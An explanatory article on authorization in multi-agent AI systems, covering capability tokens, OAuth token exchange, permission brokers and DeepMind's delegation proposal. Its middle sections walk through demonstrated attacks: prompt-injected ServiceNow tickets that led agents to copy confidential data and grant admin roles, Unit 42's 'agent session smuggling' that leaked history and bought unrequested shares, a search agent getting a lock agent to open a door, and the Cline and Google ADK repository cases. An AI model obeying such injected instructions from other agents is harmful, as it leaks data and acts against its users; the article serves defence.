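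Macaroons, an older kind of capability token, also let each holder narrow its authority. But Prakash points out that they use an HMAC, so every program that checks one has to hold a secret that also lets it forge them. That is acceptable if only one trusted service checks the tokens. In the reimbursement chain, the hospital's agent also has to check the patient's authorization, so it would need the secret.

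Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a stated purpose, because it has no rules about either. The protocol checks only that the purpose isn't empty, though, so an agent could presumably write "task" every time.

In ten runs with a real language model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran all the tests on one machine and hasn't used the protocol in production.

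A stolen token can still work until it expires, and the first version of the protocol has no working way to revoke one early. Prakash recommends lifetimes of less than an hour. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), another recent design, the verifier checks each token's signature, from the newest back to the first, and whether anyone has revoked that token. If the patient revokes the hospital's token, every token derived from it stops working too.

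### Trading one token for another

An agent can also ask a server to narrow its authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how this works in OAuth, the web standard that MCP's authorization is based on. The hospital's agent would send the token it received to an authorization server and get a new one to use with the insurer. The server could give the new token a lower limit or refuse to issue it.

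The standard dates from 2020 and leaves much of this to the server. It allows a narrower token but doesn't require one. It supports delegation, where the new token names the user and the agent acting for her, and impersonation, where the token identifies only the user. With impersonation, the insurer couldn't tell from the token that an agent had made the claim.

A token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but the standard forbids the receiver to use them in access decisions. Suppose a token shows that a claim passed, two steps ago, through a claims broker the insurer has suspended for fraud. The standard doesn't allow the insurer to reject the token for that reason. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the chain.

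*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends token exchange for agents and advises against letting a tool forward the token it received, a practice MCP forbids. Inside one company's service, it suggests transaction tokens, which apply to a single transaction and stop working if somebody changes its details, such as the amount. When a request crosses to a company with its own authorization server, the agent gets a signed grant from one server and then exchanges it for a token at the other. Employees of Amazon, OpenAI and the identity company Okta helped write the draft, and an IETF working group had adopted it by September, so this approach has a good chance of wide use.

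The three approaches compare like this for the reimbursement:

| | Evidence under a shared key | Capability token with public keys | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the authority? | Any agent with the key, which can also widen it | Each agent, without asking anyone | The authorization server |
| What does the insurer need for the check? | The shared key | The signers' public keys | The server's public key, or a query to the server |
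| Does it stop the change to 9,000 euros? | No | Yes | Yes, if the server refuses to widen a token |
| Main weakness | Every holder of the key can forge evidence | Early revocation needs extra machinery | Every company has to rely on a server, or connect several |

Capability tokens seem better suited to long chains across companies, where agents may not share a server. Token exchange fits more easily into the login systems that companies already have.

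### Four frameworks and a broker

Most developers build chains of authority with existing tools, so the defaults in those tools matter. Dantuluri and Sundi, who found that MCP's rules don't narrow authority at each handover, also examined three popular frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They asked whether the default settings would limit the damage from a hijacked model.

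None of the three frameworks had built-in limits. In LangGraph, the researchers ran a scripted agent that made calls beyond its task, and the calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they relied on reading the code. The frameworks don't claim to control authorization. Developers can add their own checks, but they have to remember to do so.

To close the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions than the last, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model.

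A test of the broker used 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on one broad credential, a compromised subagent could carry out all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could carry out an average of 1.5, exactly those its task required.

The contrast depends on how large the researchers made the simulated environment. With 81 actions, the first figure would have been 81. More usefully, the second figure depends on the task and stays the same as the company adds tools. Even this result follows almost directly from the broker's rules, so the test mainly shows that the program applies them.

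The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but these were random or altered, and any sound signature scheme should reject them. It also resisted 11 deliberate attacks. But a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim agent's identity, so the design depends on a reliable way to identify agents.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their test used a synthetic setting and no live model, and they haven't released the code or connected the broker to the frameworks. The result is therefore better treated as a demonstration of the design than as a measure of how it would perform in a real company.

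Like the reimbursement prototype, the broker protects its tokens with an HMAC. But only the broker has the secret, so the hospital's agent couldn't have changed the limit to 9,000 euros. The drawback is that the patient, the hospital and the insurer would all have to trust one broker.

Tokens also help only where a server checks them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. Some of these may be harmless public services, like the weather lookup. But the researchers also tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

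### When narrow permissions add up

A job can exceed its overall limit even when every handover satisfies the attenuation rule. *Access Control for Agentic AI* notes that two agents allowed one purchase each will make two. Suppose the travel assistant has 400 euros and gives a flight agent and a hotel agent a limit of 400 euros each. Neither limit exceeds the assistant's, but together the agents can spend 800 euros.

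Prakash's protocol doesn't prevent this, because each token has its own spending limit and nobody subtracts what other agents have spent. The assistant could split the money in advance, with 250 euros for the flight and 150 for the hotel. But if the flight costs 180, the hotel agent can't use the remaining 70 euros until somebody reassigns them. If the assistant doesn't split the money, the agents need a shared record of what is left. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the more general point that narrowing tokens offline can't settle which agent owns a shared sum.

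Permissions can also become dangerous in combination. An agent that may read confidential contracts and may send email outside the company can send the contracts to a competitor without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to each scope. At each handover, software combines the scope passed on with the scope that the receiving agent's role allows. If $A$ stands for the permitted actions and $X$ for the forbidden combinations, the result is

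$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{passed}} \cap A_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{passed}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

As with actions, each delegation can only narrow the permitted resources and classes of data, and it can add prohibitions but not remove them. Software outside the model keeps a history of the session and checks each new action against it. For example, once the agent has read a confidential contract, the software would block it from sending an outside email.

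In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the full system reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. The tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the result doesn't depend on a model resisting the attack. With the system in place, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting.

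### A permitted action with the wrong purpose

None of these checks can show whether a permitted action serves the original purpose. Suppose the hospital's agent claims 120 euros for a treatment that the patient cancelled. The amount is within the limit, the route is right and every signature is valid. Somebody would have to look at the hospital's records to discover the problem. The patient's agent can also make a mistake at the start of the chain, when it writes the authorization. If it writes 120 euros when the bill was for 12, every later agent will check the claim against the wrong limit.

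Much of an instruction's purpose is lost when software turns it into permissions. In an example from *Access Control for Agentic AI*, a user wants an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The credential may authorize the agent only to send mail, and the mail server may check only that the credential is valid. Even if both work correctly, the agent could send a different document to Bob. Kasselman and colleagues leave the translation from instructions to permissions outside the scope of their draft.

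More detailed permissions can recover some of what was lost. In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts the session also declares which resources and actions the task needs and which it must not use. In tests, this reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated data or actions from 90.5% to 12.1%. But a list of allowed actions only approximates the task's purpose, and *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that its system can't determine whether an action on the list is the right one.

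Permissions that fit an agent's plan exactly may still be broader than the task requires. *Access Control for Agentic AI* describes an agent that could write a report from a company's records either on the company's own computers or by sending the records to an outside analysis service. If the agent chooses the service, a token can limit it to exactly those records and that service, and every check will pass, even though the agent could have written the report without disclosing anything. To avoid the disclosure, the company would have to question the agent's plan before issuing the token.

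## Agents that misuse another agent's authority

Attenuation limits the authority that one agent passes to another, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a second agent's authority by getting that agent to act for it. The second agent is then a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. Security researchers have demonstrated this with agents inside one product, with agents on either side of an A2A connection, and with an outside agent that a user had installed alongside trusted ones. All three demonstrations were tests with no real victims.

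### A support ticket that reached a second agent

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage IT problems and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can do some of this work. If one agent can't finish a request, the platform looks for another that can help, even if no developer has connected the two. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported that an attacker could exploit this feature.

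Three default settings made the attack possible:

- The language model supported discovery between agents. This was true of both models that customers could choose.
- Agents published to the same channel, such as a chat assistant, joined the same team.
- Every published agent was discoverable by the rest of its team.

An administrator who published two agents for unrelated jobs in one chat assistant had therefore also connected them, possibly without realising it.

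Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research at the time, tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which only an administrator could use. One could read and summarise support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello set up an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing a prompt injection. When the administrator had an agent process this ticket, the agents copied text from a confidential ticket into it, where that account could read the text.

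ServiceNow's access rules had stopped the attacker's account from opening the confidential ticket. But Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. The same rules therefore allowed the agents to read that ticket and copy information from it into the other one. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

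Discovery could let the attacker use any tool held by any agent on the team, whereas without it the injection could probably have done little more than distort the summary of one ticket.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed in a statement to The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI", but called the discovery alarming because default settings caused the behaviour. ServiceNow has a point, since customers can change the settings and agents are more useful when they can find each other. But customers need to know that their agents are connected before they can make a sensible choice about those settings.

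AppOmni recommends the following configuration:

- Tools that change records or send email should run in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action.
- Companies should leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. It is off by default.
- Each team should contain only the agents needed for one kind of task.
- Companies should monitor what their agents do, including their messages to each other.

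Putting the agents in separate teams would probably have stopped the copied ticket, because the agent that read tickets couldn't have reached the one that updated records. Supervised mode would probably have stopped it too, because the administrator would have had to approve an update she hadn't asked for. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the last recommendation, since it launched a monitoring product for Now Assist on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025), but the other three require only changes to settings.

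### A research assistant that misled its caller

In the ServiceNow test, the attacker was a person who wrote a ticket. In October 2025, Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, showed what could happen if the attacker instead controlled an agent at the other end of an A2A connection.

The calling agent was a financial assistant that could look up a customer's portfolio and buy shares. The receiving agent was a research assistant that the attacker controlled. When the customer asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant.

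In one demonstration, the research assistant asked apparently harmless questions before it delivered the news. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the customer's conversation history. The financial assistant's log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final reply. In the other demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the customer hadn't ordered.

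The customer received the news summary both times. The developer's interface showed the exchanges in between, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling. It depends on a multi-turn exchange in which both agents remember earlier messages. A malicious agent can adapt each question to the previous answer, whereas the author of a malicious web page has to write the text in advance. The agent can also begin with questions that any research agent might ask, so that no single message looks suspicious and a filter that checks messages one at a time could pass them all.

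Unit 42 says the attack exploits the trust that agents tend to give their collaborators, not a vulnerability in A2A, and that an attacker could do the same through any protocol that supports a continuing conversation. This seems mostly right. The route planner also needed a continuing conversation to ask whether the traveller would rather save time or money, and a protocol can't determine which questions a job requires. But A2A leaves the calling agent's developers to decide which questions their agent should answer, and developers who don't think about this may release an agent that answers all of them.

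According to Unit 42, MCP servers can't carry out this attack because they generally handle isolated calls and don't use AI models. That distinction is weaker now that an MCP tool can be run by an agent and respond to a call with a question, though the user might notice if a news service asks about her savings.

The most important of the four defences Unit 42 recommends is to get a person's approval for sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a notification on the customer's phone. This would have exposed the share purchase. Unit 42 also recommends that the calling agent's software compare the remote agent's messages with the original request and end the session if they drift too far. A share purchase is not part of a request for news, but a question about the customer's investments could seem relevant to investment news, so this check might have missed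 the leak.

The other two defences are signed Agent Cards and an interface that shows the customer what her agent is doing. Signing would have identified the research assistant's operator, but Unit 42 accepts that a signature doesn't stop somebody from subverting a trusted agent.

### A search agent and a smart lock

An agent from an outside developer can also run alongside the user's own agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who installs a web browser that comes with a search agent. The user's system already has an agent that controls the smart lock on the front door. The search agent can search the web but can't operate the lock.

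The search agent's developer has given it malicious instructions that the user can't see. When the user runs a search, the search agent asks the other agents on the system to unlock the door. The lock agent has permission to unlock the door, and it does so.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on AIOS-AutoGen, in which every agent receives every message. They also carried out similar attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly. An honest search agent could cause the same harm if it read a web page containing a prompt injection. The study gives no success rates, so it shows that these attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

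Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by comparing what an agent does with what the user's request requires. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil request $q$, an action $\tau$ is an escalation when

$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

If the user searches for a soup recipe, $T_q$ includes searching the web but not unlocking the door. This definition covers the lock agent's action even though the agent had permission to take it. But software usually doesn't know $T_q$ in advance.

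The researchers' defence, SEAgent, approximates it with rules about where requests come from:

1. Developers label each agent, tool and database. The search agent counts as unverified, and the tool that unlocks the door as highly sensitive.
2. As the agents work, SEAgent records which agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with its rules. One rule blocks an unverified agent from causing the use of any tool above low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie in between.

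In the smart-lock case, SEAgent blocked the action because the path ran from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. The check doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so a more persuasive message wouldn't have helped the attacker.

Most of the measurements come from other tests:

| Test | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39% | 0% |
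| Successful attacks through poisoned databases | 50–80%, depending on the type of harm | 0% |
| Correct tool calls in ordinary tasks, with SEAgent's memory component on | 73% | 68% |
| Smart lock | The door unlocks | SEAgent blocks the action |

SEAgent had a low false alarm rate. It wrongly flagged two harmless tasks, both because an agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled an unverified source, before doing something more sensitive. The checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

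The zeros come from benchmarks that attack single agents, so they are less relevant to delegation. The smart lock attack is the only one between agents for which the researchers report SEAgent's effect. They also gave teams of agents ordinary travel and mortgage tasks, and the teams did slightly or moderately better with SEAgent. But the tools were simulated and the researchers left out the labels and rules, so the results don't show how often the rules would interfere with legitimate teamwork.

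Such rules would probably block legitimate requests fairly often. For example, the user might ask the search agent to find out when her guest's train arrives and have the door unlocked then. The rule would block this too, unless she changed it to ask for her approval. SEAgent also depends on correct labels and allows any action that no rule covers.

### Incidents with real victims

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case closer to a real attack, involving agents in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent sorted code changes that anyone could submit. A second agent had broader abilities and took requests only from people with a trusted role in the project. But the first agent posted its comments through an account that had such a role. An outsider could therefore submit a change containing a prompt injection, get the first agent to post a request,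 and have the second agent act on it.

Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar Security, tested this in a laboratory copy of the repository. The attack could have created a false record that a malicious change had passed review. Google replied that a person would still have had to merge the change, declined to pay a reward, and made the repository more secure. Lisichkin found a similar flaw in a pair of agents that Google added a few days later, and Google fixed that too.

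OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) classifies the finding as an incident in which harm occurred, but an AI system wrote that classification. Lisichkin doesn't report that anyone used the flaw to harm the project. The case is better treated as a demonstration of a flaw in a live system, although Lisichkin found that other people had been trying prompt injections on the same repository.

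According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), somebody used a stolen credential on 17 February to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, another agent, without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads and traces the stolen credential to a prompt injection in the title of a bug report, which an AI agent had read and obeyed. Cline says the release contained no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program.

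Willison (2026) explains how a low-trust agent gave an attacker access to a release credential. The process that sorted Cline's bug reports shared stored files with the process that published new versions, so an attacker who controlled the first could corrupt files that the second would load. A researcher who had already found the weakness says in the AI Incident Database that he tested it only on a copy of Cline's repository and that somebody else carried out the attack. The attacker misused the authority of an automated release process, not of a second agent.

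In another campaign that month, an AI bot broke into five of the seven open-source projects it targeted, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. The bot also tried to manipulate another agent, Claude Code, through a file of project instructions, but Claude detected the attempt. The July intrusion at Hugging Face also had a real victim, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributes it to software vulnerabilities and stolen credentials.

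None of these is a documented case of an attacker harming a real victim by getting one agent to misuse another's authority, and Unit 42 hadn't seen its own attack outside the laboratory. This is only modestly reassuring, because attackers may not have had many targets. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and concluded that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, as Unit 42's would have if the customer had looked only at her news summary.

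### How the defences compare

The three demonstrations suggest three kinds of defence, which work unevenly across the cases:

| | Copied ticket | Leaked history and share purchase | Unlocked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit which agents can find each other | Separate teams would have kept the ticket agent away from the record agent | No help once the financial assistant had chosen the research assistant | The lock agent wouldn't have received the request |
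| Treat other agents' messages as untrusted data | Would help if the ticket agent hadn't already misled the record agent | Would help against the purchase, less against the questions | The lock agent would have had to check that the user wanted the door open |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | Permission to categorise one ticket wouldn't cover copying another | Could block the purchase, but not necessarily the leak | SEAgent blocked the action |

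Limiting discovery takes little effort and works well for agents that have no reason to communicate, such as a search agent and a lock. It is less useful when the system is meant to connect the agents. It also covers only known connections. The agents in Google's repository communicated through public comments, so a company that checked only its discovery settings would have missed the link between them.

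An agent that treats replies as untrusted data can use the information in them but doesn't follow instructions in them. For example, the financial assistant could summarise the research assistant's news but wouldn't follow an instruction from it to buy shares. Claude Code's warning header on subagents' reports has the same purpose.

This is hard to enforce because the wording alone doesn't show whether an instruction is legitimate. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file, which could be part of a clean-up the user wants or an attempt to destroy her data. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both. Siu and colleagues argue that software should instead check whether the source had the authority to give the instruction and whether the action serves the user's task. But the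 software would first have to work out which input caused the action, and there is no reliable way to determine this from a neural network.

Filters have had mixed results. ServiceNow's protection didn't stop Costello's attacks. In a later test on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications, Unit 42 got agents to reveal their instructions and misuse their tools. According to another summary on daily.dev, Bedrock's built-in protections blocked all of those attacks once Unit 42 turned the protections on. A filter is worth having, but blocking one set of attacks is weak evidence that it will block others.

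Untrusted data can also cause harm without changing an agent's plan. Ji and colleagues tested a system in which one model plans the steps and another, with no access to tools, reads outside text. In their test, a homeowner asked the system to give her daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had tampered with the message, so the system gave the attacker access even though it followed the correct plan.

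Permissions enforced by ordinary software are the most dependable of the three defences, because they still apply after an attacker has fooled the model. But they have to check what the task requires. ServiceNow's access rules and the role check in Google's repository both ran outside the model, yet they let the attack through because they only checked whose account was acting. A narrow token for each task would have been better. The ticket agent could have received permission only to read the new ticket and set its category, and it could have passed no more than that to the record agent.

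Even a narrow token might not have prevented the financial assistant's leak, because the assistant had a legitimate reason to send messages to the research assistant. The developers could have prevented the leak by using a separate subagent that received only the request for market news. However many questions the research assistant asked, the subagent would have had no portfolio or conversation history to reveal.

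## A proposal for deciding what to delegate and to whom

Narrow permissions limit the harm a misled agent can do, but somebody still has to decide which jobs to give an agent and how closely to watch it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, proposes a general method for making these decisions. The method is an untested design, and the paper reports no experiments, although *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) calls it an empirical study. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), which takes a more mathematical approach to the same problem, notes that the DeepMind paper contains no formal bounds or theorems.

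Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does which task. These decisions cover the authority and accountability that pass with any delegated job, as well as clear roles and intentions and ways to establish trust between the parties. Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database and delete the old one. An agent can easily split this job into copying, comparing and deleting, but that doesn't settle who may order the deletion, how many missing records are acceptable, or who is accountable if some are lost.

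### An email and a database

The proposal lists eleven properties of a task, of which four matter most for control. Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and deleting a database as an irreversible one. If the company also wants to write to a customer about the move, the two jobs might compare like this:

| Property | Drafting the email | Deleting the old database |
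|---|---|---|
| How easily can somebody check the result? | An employee can read the draft in a minute | It is easy to see that the database is gone, but hard to tell whether anyone still needed it |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes, by discarding the draft | Only if it has a complete backup |
| How serious is a mistake? | Not very, before anyone sends the email | Possibly very serious |
| How much private context does the agent need? | Perhaps the customer's earlier messages | Only the name of the database |

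The email agent can therefore have a lot of autonomy. It can choose the wording, and an employee only needs to read the finished draft. The agent that deletes the database should have almost no autonomy, with permission to delete only one named database, for a short time, after a person has approved it. The company should monitor the copying and comparing, while it can still correct mistakes. Monitoring the deletion itself wouldn't help much, because a progress report would only record the loss.

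Private context is a greater concern with the email agent than with the deletion agent. The deletion agent doesn't have to read any records, while an email agent run by another company could leak the customer's messages even if its draft is perfect. The delegating company could let that agent choose the wording but withhold the messages.

A small change to a job can also alter how much control it needs. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible, so the email agent needs closer supervision once it can send emails itself. A tested backup makes the deletion mostly reversible, and setting one up is probably easier than finding an agent that never makes mistakes.

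Software needs some way to recognise risky actions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server label its tools with hints, including whether a tool only reads data and whether its changes are destructive. Without a label, the client should assume that a tool can make destructive changes. But the destructive label only distinguishes changes that destroy something from changes that add something, so a server could honestly label an email tool as non-destructive even though nobody can take back the emails it sends.

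### Lessons from human organisations

The principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) with different interests. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although models have behaved deceptively in controlled experiments. An agent can also satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose, for example by adding duplicate records to reach a target. The problem is likely to grow when agents work for different companies. A database vendor's agent, for instance, may recommend more storage than the customer needs.

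Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise well. If a person needs six minutes to review a proposed deletion, she can review ten an hour. A company whose agents propose 40 an hour needs four reviewers, fewer proposed deletions, or a way to decide which ones a person must review.

An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a difference in rank or experience that hinders communication. A senior person may leave out details that a junior one needs, and the junior one may not dare to object. Cognition's manager agents left out details because they assumed that their child agents knew everything they knew. Child agents can also fail to object, because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

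The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a worker follows without questioning them. Tomasev and Yadav (2026), in *How agents can delegate better*, trace the term to a 1938 book by the business executive Chester Barnard. In their example, a sales representative whose manager asks her to attend a client pitch would probably just go. An AI agent's zone depends on its safety training and system instructions, and the agent normally complies with any request that doesn't violate them.

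This can carry an error down a chain of three agents:

1. A manager tells agent A, "Once everything has been copied, get rid of the old customer database."
2. Agent A sees that the copying program has finished and tells agent B, "The copy is done. Remove the old customer database."
3. Agent B tells agent C, "Delete `customers_old`."
4. Agent C has permission to delete that database, and does so.

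If the program skipped 2,000 of the 100,000 records, the company has now lost them. The manager's condition became an unchecked claim at the first handover and was left out of the second, although nobody attacked the system and no agent exceeded its authority.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a permitted request, or ask a person about it, when the context makes it ambiguous. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". In this chain, agent C is the least able to do this because its instruction is clear. Agent A could have checked the number of records, or passed on the manager's exact words so that the other agents could ask about them. But passing on more context conflicts with the advice to protect privacy by giving each agent as little information as possible.

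### Choosing an agent

An agent can do a job itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. For outside agents, the proposal recommends markets where callers advertise tasks and agents or people bid for them, much as Smith's processors did. In a sample bid, a coding agent offers to do a job in 300 seconds for 5 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and posts a 0.50 USDC bond. The caller and the winning bidder then agree on a contract that covers performance, checks, progress reports and penalties. The contract should also protect the bidder, for instance with compensation if the caller cancels.

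To compare bids, the caller needs to know how good the agents are. The proposal distinguishes reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the caller's own judgement of whether the agent suits a particular job. An agent with a thousand good email drafts may have an excellent reputation and still be a bad choice for deleting a database. Agents could also improve their records by accepting only easy jobs. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest signed credentials for specific skills. Agents that callers trust little would get spending caps and mandatory oversight, and those with a good record would get more freedom.

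An experiment by Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, illustrates why agents shouldn't rate themselves. In a simulation of ten agents, three exaggerated their quality enough to have the highest scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the work was:

- 0.68 when the caller chose at random;
- 0.55 when it chose the agent with the highest self-reported score;
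- 0.95 when it knew each agent's true quality.

The first comparison depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Choosing agents by their self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations. It also did slightly worse in a small test with Claude models (8.90 out of 10, against 9.30), but in that test always choosing the best model did no better than choosing at random. The simulation's third result assumes perfect knowledge, and Prakash acknowledges that the experiment includes no actual system for verifying quality.

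### Checking the work

The proposal's main safety rule is "contract-first decomposition". A caller should delegate a task only if it can verify the result precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting the task until it can verify each part. For example, "move our customers to the new database" is too vague to check, but it could be split into parts that are much easier to check, such as "copy these 100,000 records" and "restore the backup on a test machine". *DelegateEval* (2026), a method for evaluating platforms for personal service agents, draws on the same idea and checks whether each task's result can be verified independently.

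Monitoring can cover only the final result or also the steps that lead to it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the steps too when a task is long or critical. If agent A delegates to agent B, and B delegates to agent C, A may have no contract with C and no way to observe it. B would then monitor C and send A a signed report, for example that C finished its part with a quality score of 0.87. The signature shows that B gave this score, but A still has to decide whether B is a good judge. To address this, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring.

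The caller can verify the finished work by inspecting it, paying an auditor, asking for a cryptographic proof, or having several agents check it and rewarding those who agree with the majority. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, could show that a program had compared all the customer records without revealing any of them, but not that it had compared the right fields. The majority method is weaker if the agents all run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake.

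### What MCP and A2A still lack

Tomašev and colleagues argue that MCP and A2A don't provide enough for this kind of delegation. Their criticisms hold up unevenly against the 2026 versions:

| Criticism | Position in the 2026 versions |
|---|---|
| MCP gives callers all-or-nothing access to a tool | Overstated, because servers can require different permissions for different operations |
| MCP doesn't support deep delegation chains | Still true |
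| MCP has no system for reputation or liability | Still true |
| A2A has no standard place for proof that an agent completed a task | Still true, though an extension could carry one |
| A2A has no structured negotiation over scope, cost and liability | Still true, though agents can negotiate in ordinary messages |

The Model Context Protocol's July rules let a server determine which permissions a call needs based on the call's inputs. For example, a database tool could accept a search from a client with read access but require broader permission for a deletion. The protocol doesn't require servers to do this, and authorization is optional.

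The proposal describes A2A's Agent Card as listing an agent's prices and verifiers, but Google Cloud's list of fields for version 1.0 has neither. Version 1.0 lets a vendor sign its card, but artifacts have no standard field for a signature or proof. A caller can check an artifact before accepting it, but the protocol doesn't help with this.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a verification policy to each A2A task. Before the work begins, the caller would state what evidence it will accept, such as a signed test log, and an agent that couldn't provide that evidence would decline the job. Developers could probably build this as an extension. AGNTCY points out that A2A's guidance treats extension data from outside parties as untrusted, so the caller should still check the log.

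The proposal also includes a monitoring stream for protocols such as MCP, with four levels of detail ranging from a sign that the agent is running to its full internal state. Few vendors would offer the highest level to competitors or anyone else, given that A2A's designers chose to keep agents opaque.

### When checking costs too much

All this negotiating and checking takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable tasks with low stakes may not justify it. They give no formula, but a simple one shows the trade-off. If $p$ is the chance of an error, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $q$ the share of errors that a check catches, the check is worth its cost $c$ when

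$$c < q\,p\,L.$$

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and costs 2 euros. If one email draft in 100 has an error that would cost 20 euros, checking each draft saves 0.18 euros on average, which is less than the check costs. If one deletion in 1,000 destroys data worth 50,000 euros, checking each deletion saves 45 euros on average, so the check is worth paying for.

However, callers rarely know $p$, especially for rare failures. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 jobs has a 61% chance of completing 500 jobs without one. A good reputation is therefore weakest as evidence about rare but serious mistakes.

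Competition makes this worse, because an agent that skips expensive checks can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues recommend mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions, and a minimum level of reliability for all users, so that safety isn't limited to those who can afford to pay more.

Some results are hard to check at any level of detail. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well at software partly because programs can test the output, while a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. An agent could split a legal opinion into 50 citations and verify each one, but the advice could still be bad. The sepsis program had a similar problem, which was visible only in the program as a whole.

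Tomasev and Yadav concede that a plan in which agents can grade every part "may not always be possible", and they see the parts agents can't grade as the best places to use human judgement. That is reasonable, but it weakens the original rule that delegation should depend on precise verification, and it brings back the limits on how much work people can review.

People also need practice to judge work well, so the proposal suggests occasionally giving them tasks that an agent could have done (The Decoder, *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*).

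### Who keeps the records and pays for mistakes

Under the proposal, liability follows the contracts. If agent C loses the customer records, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. In practice, the companies behind the agents would presumably have to pay. If B's company is bankrupt, A may recover nothing, because it has no contract with C.

A "liability firebreak" would limit this problem in long chains. At a set point, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. If the agent accepts, the person has a clear party to claim from, but the claim is only useful if that party can cover the loss. The 0.50 USDC bond in the sample bid would cover almost none of the loss if a company lost data worth 50,000 euros.

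The receiving agent would put up a financial stake before starting. The caller could dispute the result within a fixed period by putting up a matching bond. If software couldn't decide who was right, a panel of experts or agents would. If the company discovered the missing records after the dispute period, the agent would lose reputation but not its stake.

*AESP* (2026), a protocol for economic activity by agents, implements several of these ideas in software, with eight deterministic policy checks, a queue for human review and commitments signed by both sides. It doesn't settle who would run a reputation system that competing companies all accept.

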